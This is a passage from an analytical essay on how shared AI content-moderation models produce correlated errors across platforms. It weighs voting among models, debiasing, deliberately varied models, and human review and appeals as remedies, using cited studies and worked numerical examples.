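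One clear advantage of sharing an algorithm is that discrimination may be easier to find and correct. If a vendor stops its model from reacting to the word "gay", users of every site that runs the model benefit on the same day.

### Effort, gaming and experiments

Another objection to a shared algorithm is that it leaves people less room to improve their results. Someone rejected by one firm can learn from the experience before applying to the next, unless the next firm reuses the first one's score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible shared algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as their education. They add that separate algorithms favor people who can apply many times. For speech, separate algorithms would similarly favor people with the time to build a following on several platforms. But if the moderator is reacting to a speaker's dialect, she can't reasonably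 be expected to change it to improve her chances.

The opposite worry is that a shared algorithm gives people too much control, because anyone who learns to fool it can fool every firm. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can also encourage gaming, since an applicant may do better by fooling one firm than by improving her skills. This reply is weaker for spammers, who want to reach every site, because one successful disguise works on all the sites that share a moderator.

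Hedden and Raghavan find their last objection, about information, more persuasive. Separate algorithms can together draw on more evidence than any one of them has, and they produce more experiments. In one of their models, people take turns choosing between two options whose average rewards they don't know, and each person picks the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few unlucky results can make them all abandon the better option for good. If they are divided into groups that see only their own records, one group's bad luck doesn't affect the others. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better when everyone shares one record.

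Moderation has a similar problem, because a platform learns how users react to a kind of post only if it leaves some of those posts up. Suppose five platforms are considering whether to allow reclaimed slurs. Posts containing them draw a serious complaint 10% of the time, and a platform will drop the idea if at least two of the first five posts in a trial draw one. If all five platforms rely on the same trial, there is about an 8% chance that they all drop the idea. If each runs its own independent trial, the chance is about one in 280,000.

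The theorem fits speech better than hiring because one site's choice doesn't use up another's options. But Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms already experiment, and that even a little randomness or variety among users can be enough for learning. The theorem and simulations therefore show how shared moderation could stop platforms from testing one another's norms, but they don't show that this is happening.

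### Is inconsistency worse?

Fasching and Lelkes documented large disagreements between moderators and regard disagreement itself as the problem. They argue that when one system flags a post and another accepts it, moderation seems arbitrary and loses public trust, and some groups get less protection than others. They call for common standards and combining models to reduce the variation between groups. Both steps would probably make platforms' decisions, including the wrong ones, more alike.

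Gomez and colleagues object more strongly, comparing a model whose answer depends on its random seed to a judge who flips a coin. Drawing on an international human rights treaty, they argue that such a decision violates procedural justice even if it is correct, because no rule produced it. The user also can't effectively challenge it, since nobody can tell from one model alone that another seed would have changed the answer. In their view, an undue removal is just as severe even if the same model corrected a mistake elsewhere.

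This contradicts Creel and Hellman, who think an isolated arbitrary decision is harmless in itself. For platforms, Gomez and colleagues make the stronger argument, because a site that publishes rules invites users to expect decisions based on them. But their argument doesn't favour convergence. If five platforms adopt the same copy of a model, their decisions will agree but still depend on a random seed, and the same arbitrary result will apply on all five.

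They also accept that clear, explainable differences in decision-making between platforms wouldn't violate procedural justice, so a gaming forum and a children's site can treat the same swear word differently without being arbitrary. Consistency matters most between similar posts on the same site, and a site can improve it without adopting its rivals' model.

### When platforms share the decision itself

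Platforms sometimes share decisions deliberately. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) uses the term "content cartels" for platforms that cooperate to remove posts or people without adequate oversight. Its main example is a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. Large platforms announced the database in 2016, under pressure from European legislators after the attacks in Paris and Brussels. By early 2020, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, was running it. When one member added a video's fingerprint, the others could detect copies.

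Douek recognizes that cooperation between platforms has real benefits. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove them all. Joining the forum let him find propaganda without doing that, so sharing decisions protected some speech. Cooperation also addresses the problem of removed material moving to other services. When Telegram expelled Islamic State accounts, their users moved to Riot, and when Riot acted too, they moved to TamTam, a smaller service.

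But a mistake can spread as easily as a correct decision. In 2008 Britain's Internet Watch Foundation mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to an older database, of child abuse images. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain could no longer edit Wikipedia at all. "Terrorist content" is much harder to define than child abuse, and journalists and human rights groups may have good reasons to share it.

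In February 2020, Douek wrote that nobody outside the forum could see what the terrorism database contained or who had added an entry, and that no independent body could review it. Members didn't have to remove every match, but small platforms rarely had the staff to check them. A user who won an appeal on one site might still have to fight the same decision on the others. Douek proposed that a successful appeal on any site should lead to a correction in the shared database.

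Shared error also makes agreement less informative. Suppose a disputed video is equally likely to be permitted or forbidden, and each platform judges such videos correctly 80% of the time. If three platforms independently decide that it is forbidden, the chance that they are right is 98.5%. If one platform decides and the other two copy it, the chance is still 80%, although the public sees the same three removals. Douek calls this a false equilibrium, because people may mistake a single decision for a consensus.

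She allows for some cooperation between platforms, which is easiest to defend when the material is illegal and fairly easy to define and small sites can't build the tools to find it, provided that outsiders can check the results. When speech is legal and people disagree about whether it is acceptable, she thinks each platform should make and defend its own rules. By that standard, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech are poor candidates for shared decisions. A shared AI moderator also carries a broader risk than a hash database, because a systematic error in the model affects every post of a certain kind, including future posts, while a wrong hash affects only copies of one image or video.

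### Appeals, self-censorship and unprotected groups

Correlated errors may also make appeals less effective. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes 100 permitted posts, everyone who posted them appeals, and a second model with a 10% error rate decides the appeals. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it restores about 90 posts. If it repeats three quarters of the first model's errors, as the near-identical copies trained by Gomez and colleagues did on one dataset, it restores only 25. That overlap was measured on test sentences rather than appeals, and applying it to a real platform means guessing how similar the platform's two models are.

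Correlated errors could cause either more or less self-censorship than scattered ones. A person who finds that no platform accepts a subject may stop writing about it, while someone who can still post about it elsewhere may continue. But scattered errors expose more people to wrongful removals. If someone publishes the same ten permitted posts on each of three platforms, and each platform wrongly removes 10% of posts, she has a 96% chance of losing at least one copy when all the errors are independent. When the three platforms make identical errors, the chance is 65%. Inconsistent decisions also make it harder to learn what the rules allow. Without data on how people respond to each pattern of error, any claim that correlation silences more people is conjecture.

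There is firmer evidence for the concern that some groups are left unprotected. All five services in the 2025 audit tended to miss implicit hate, though not necessarily in the same posts. Platforms that rely on the same sources can also share gaps in protection without any AI. Douek reports that Facebook and Twitter removed Islamic State extremists more often than white supremacists because the US government kept no equivalent lists of white supremacists. If every platform misses the same threat, the people targeted can't escape it by switching platforms, and there is no better-performing platform to compare against to find what the others miss.

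## Would varied models, voting or human review reduce the risk?

To catch errors that a single model would miss, a platform could have several models judge each post and follow the majority. The more the models' errors overlap, the less this helps.

### Voting

Suppose n moderators vote on each post, the error in each vote has variance v, and r is the average correlation between two moderators' errors. The variance of the sum of the votes has a term v for each vote and a term rv for each ordered pair of votes. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average vote:

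(nv + n(n − 1)rv) ÷ n² = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent votes would have a variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine voters and a correlation of 0.44, m, the equivalent number of independent voters, is 9 ÷ 4.52, or 1.99. Eighteen such voters would count as 2.12 independent ones, and a panel of any size would count as no more than 1 ÷ 0.44, or 2.27.

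These numbers are realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on four tasks of 1,000 items each, none of which involved moderation.

| Task | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority | Accuracy of best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
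| The same task with other sentences | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is likelier? | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first task, asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Cleverer methods of combining the votes barely helped. The most reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges with the same error rates would achieve.

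Voting can help even when the effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels, calculated that its 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), another test from outside moderation, the best model beat the panel. It answered 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong answer. The majority still did about ten percentage points better than the average model, so voting can be worthwhile for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

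The average correlation can't predict how well a vote will work. Take the earlier example of three moderators that each wrongly remove 100 of 1,000 permitted posts, with each pair sharing 50 errors. The result of a vote depends on whether all the pairs share the same 50:

| | Each pair shares different posts | All three share the same posts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
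| Wrongly removed by majority vote | 150 | 50 |
| Wrongly removed by all three | 0 | 50 |

In the first case, voting is worse than using any single moderator. In the second, it halves the errors to 50, but no method that picks one of the moderators' answers can correct those 50.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit with 67 models. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model based on correlations between pairs had predicted only 2.1%. Chen also tried to train software to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. In a test with 15 models, the software achieved almost none of the possible gain.

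The best evidence for voting in moderation comes from a competition to classify German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system that used nine voters for each of four tasks, such as detecting calls to action and defamation. The voters differed in their language model, their training method or the categories they had learned, and the system came first in all four tasks. In cross-validation, leaving out one of the three groups of voters lowered the score by 2.3 to 8.3 points, although some of that loss came from having fewer voters. The paper doesn't report how the best single voter did on the final test, or whether errors differed between target groups.

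Variety also took a lot of computing time. Training the 469 candidate models took about 4,000 hours of processor time, and running nine of them one after another to vote on a single tweet took 6 to 13 seconds.

A panel can also make platforms more alike. If five independent moderators each wrongly remove 10% of permitted posts, a majority vote among them wrongly removes about 0.86%. Five platforms that all adopt this panel will make far fewer errors in total, but about 856 of every 100,000 permitted posts will be removed from all five. If each platform instead used a different one of the five moderators, only about one post in 100,000 would be removed from all five.

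### Removing the common cause

Developers can try to debias the moderators themselves. Adding harmless examples to the training data cut the measured bias of Jigsaw's early model by just under 30%. A language model can now write the missing examples. Steigerwald and colleagues added 2,634 tweets written by GPT-5.4 to their rarest categories, but they didn't measure the benefit, and they warn that such tweets may carry the generator's quirks. Moderators trained on text from the same generator could all pick up those quirks.

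More varied annotators could correct labels that outsiders get wrong, provided they judge independently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labeled the themes of conversations about health and city life. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. The models then scored better against the labels they had influenced. A diverse team of annotators who all see the same model's suggestions may therefore produce less diverse labels than one would expect from its membership.

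Counterfactual training makes the model treat different groups alike. During training, the developer swaps the group named in a sentence and penalises any change in the score:

Penalty = ordinary training error + λ × |score(x) − score(x′)|

A larger λ puts more weight on equal treatment. Garg and colleagues, who proposed a version of this method in 2018, found that it reduced the differences without harming overall performance but had mixed effects on error rates between groups. The method also needs a list of groups, and developers who copy the same incomplete list will leave out the same groups.

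If all developers copy a fix, bias can fall while correlation stays the same. Suppose two platforms use identical moderators and install the same fix. For 1,000 permitted posts, 200 of them about a minority, the results might be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed, about the minority | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Wrongly removed, other posts | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
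| Wrongly removed by both platforms | 160 | 100 |
| Correlation of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Actual ÷ expected joint errors | 6.25 | 10 |

The fix removes the group bias, and 60 fewer posts disappear from both platforms, but the moderators still make exactly the same errors as each other. The figure in the last row gets worse because it rises as errors become rarer. If the moderators had shared only their harshness towards the minority, their errors would be independent after the fix.

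### Deliberate variety

Buying models from different companies is the simplest way to add variety, but it seems to help only a little. The table shows the average correlation between models' errors in three studies, none of them about moderation.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
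| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In Kohli's test, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

Replacing a moderator with one whose errors are less correlated may not reduce joint errors if the replacement is less accurate. If two moderators each err on 10% of posts and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of posts. Replacing one with a moderator from another model family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce joint errors to 3.3%. But if the replacement errs on 15% of posts, the joint error rate is 4.3%, slightly higher than with the original pair.

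Platforms can also give the same model different rules. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) ran five copies of a small GPT model, each with instructions that emphasised either preventing harm, understanding context, community norms, free expression or the law. On 762 of 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset, no more than three of the five copies agreed. Instructions with different aims can therefore change decisions considerably, whereas Fasching and Lelkes found that rewording a prompt hardly changed them.

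If each community writes its own rules, different decisions about the same post can all be correct. But users have to learn more sets of rules, and a shared model may misread a post the same way under all of them. If it can't recognise a friendly use of a slur, it will misapply every policy that allows friendly uses and bans hostile ones.

User-chosen filters let each reader decide what to hide, so a mistake hides a post from some readers instead of the whole site. But a person who hides threats against herself can't stop others from seeing them, and filters don't remove illegal posts. If all the filters use one model, readers can change the threshold but not how the model ranks posts.

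Choosing at random among equally good models keeps average accuracy the same. It also means that a user's outcome can differ purely by chance, which is the arbitrariness Gomez and colleagues object to. The benefit of choosing at random would be small if the models were as alike as Gomez and colleagues' copies, which shared most of their errors.

Choosing a model at random for each upload would also encourage people to keep trying. If each attempt at posting abuse had an independent 90% chance of being caught, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Assigning each account to one model would prevent this, but some users would then have a stricter moderator than others.

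### Training against monoculture

Cohen and colleagues asked how a developer could train several models from one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same case. The simplest method is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If a model trained on one part gets a particular post wrong with probability q, all k models get it wrong with probability qᵏ. With five models and a q of 10%, the probability that all of them are wrong is 0.001%. But each model learns from only a fifth of the data, so the developer would have to collect five times as much to give each model the original amount.

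Another method trains every model on all the data but with different random seeds. This can prevent only those errors that depend on the seed. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for training methods that are stable in a particular sense: if the seed stays the same and the data are replaced with a new sample, the model's answer about any given post changes with probability ρ at most. As long as q is below one half, the following bound holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets:

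Chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 10%, ρ is 1% and there are five models, the bound is 0.24% and holds for at least 90% of datasets. Stability produces variety because an answer that barely depends on the data must depend mostly on the seed, so each new seed is a fresh chance to get the post right. Training this stably can require so much data that the researchers consider splitting the data more practical in most cases.

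Neither method can fill gaps in the data. In the earlier example of a group that writes one post in 1,000, a developer would need about 4,600 posts to have a more than 99% chance of including at least one from the group. Wrong labels are also a problem. If annotators nearly always mislabel a friendly use of a slur, each model might get such a post wrong 95% of the time. Five models trained on separate parts of the data would then all be wrong 77% of the time. The paper offers proofs but no experiments, so the effect of its methods on real moderators is unknown.

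### When do human reviewers correct a model?

Human review can reduce how often platforms that share a model wrongly remove the same posts. Suppose the model wrongly flags the same 100 posts on two sites. If the reviewers on each site independently clear 90% of them, each site removes 10 posts, and about one is removed from both. If the reviewers accept half of the flags without checking them and clear 90% of the rest, each site removes 55 posts, and about 30 are removed from both.

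Experiments have found both correction and deference:

- In hiring, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who chose from an AI's recommendations produced fairer shortlists for gender than the AI alone. The fairness score was 0.791 with recruiters and at most 0.699 without them. Recruiters who searched without the AI's recommendations did slightly better still, at 0.813.
- On Wikipedia, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, found that automatic flags made moderators more likely to undo edits, especially those of established editors. The flags seem to have made moderators rely less on signs of status, such as having a profile page.
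- In disputes between customers and merchants, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, found that advice labelled as AI reduced most of people's biases towards the more powerful side, but amplified one and introduced another. Only some of the 50 participants received advice, and it was actually based on human judgements, so the experiment didn't test a real model's errors.
- In hiring and lending, EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

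Giving reviewers more work can make them less accurate. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Professional moderators may be less prone to this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of overreliance on AI when experts did tasks from their own field.

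Good explanations can also help. In *BiasX* (2023), people judged difficult toxic posts more accurately when a model explained the prejudice a post implied, and more accurately still when an expert had written the explanation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that language models summarise evidence and draft justifications for the people who decide appeals. But if the model that removed the post also writes the summary, the summary may steer the reviewer towards the original mistake. Platforms could reduce this risk by asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the model's.

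Appeals correct only the mistakes that someone challenges. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts. If users appeal 20 of those removals and reviewers get 90% of the appeals right, the platform restores 18 posts. Someone who writes a hateful post has no reason to appeal when a moderator leaves it up, so the people it targets need a separate way to report it.

Human review is also scarce. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that the moderation staff Twitter reported could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but would leave Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment by a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, suggests that language models could free people for the complex cases, but the platform then has to identify those cases.

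### Sending disputed posts to people

One approach is to send human reviewers the posts on which models disagree. Wawer and Chudziak examined the verdicts and reasons their five copies gave, then compared the results with how much human annotators had disagreed about the same items.

| Copies' verdicts | Copies' reasons | Items | Average human disagreement, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
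| Mostly agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

They suggest giving priority to the last group, where the copies noticed similar things but reached different verdicts. Reasons and votes together identified the items people disputed most somewhat better than votes alone (AUC 0.72 versus 0.66). But people also disagreed considerably about the 41 items on which the copies gave similar verdicts for similar reasons, and a platform using this method might well decide those automatically.

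Errors that all the models make are a more serious gap, as they are in audits that check only disagreements. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of the more accurate model's errors that a second model exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − J ÷ (the lower of the two error rates)

The two moderators from earlier each wrongly remove 100 of 1,000 permitted posts and share 40 of those errors, so C is 60%. If people correctly judge all 120 posts on which the two disagree, the platform has fewer errors, but the 40 that remain are all shared. In Kohli's first task, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

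Having people review the posts that a single model is uncertain about has a similar weakness. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), an early proposal of this kind, warned that models may rely too much on superficial cues. A model that treats a group's name as a sign of abuse can be confident in a wrong decision, and that post would not be sent to a reviewer.

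The platform can have people check a random sample of unanimous decisions. In the example with 1,000 posts, the two moderators agree about 880. A random tenth of these would contain about four of the 40 shared errors. Checking them corrects few posts, but the platform can use the results to estimate that about one in 22 unanimous decisions is wrong and to identify which kinds of posts to add to the training data.

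### What each remedy can change

| Remedy | Bias | Correlation between platforms | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data, labels or counterfactual training | Reduces it directly | Reduces only the part that bias caused | Unchanged |
| Voting within a platform | Reduces it only if most voters don't share it | Can increase if platforms use the same panel | Unchanged |
| Different base models, split data or random choice | Little effect if the labels are biased | Reduces it, often only slightly | Unchanged |
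| Community rules and user-chosen filters | May remain in the model | Makes decisions less alike | Leaves authors more places or readers |
| Independent human review | Can correct it or add human bias | Reduces it if reviewers don't defer | Can prevent a wrongful removal |
| Appeals | Mostly unchanged | Reduces it if the second decision is independent | Shortens the harm for those who appeal |

Debiasing should come first when an audit finds that several moderators are biased against the same group, because it still helps when every competitor adopts it. If the shared errors aren't concentrated on one group, independent human review is more promising, because switching to another company's model has so far made little difference. Community rules and user-chosen filters are most useful where people disagree about what the rules should be, but they work poorly against threats, which harm their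 targets even if only some readers see them.
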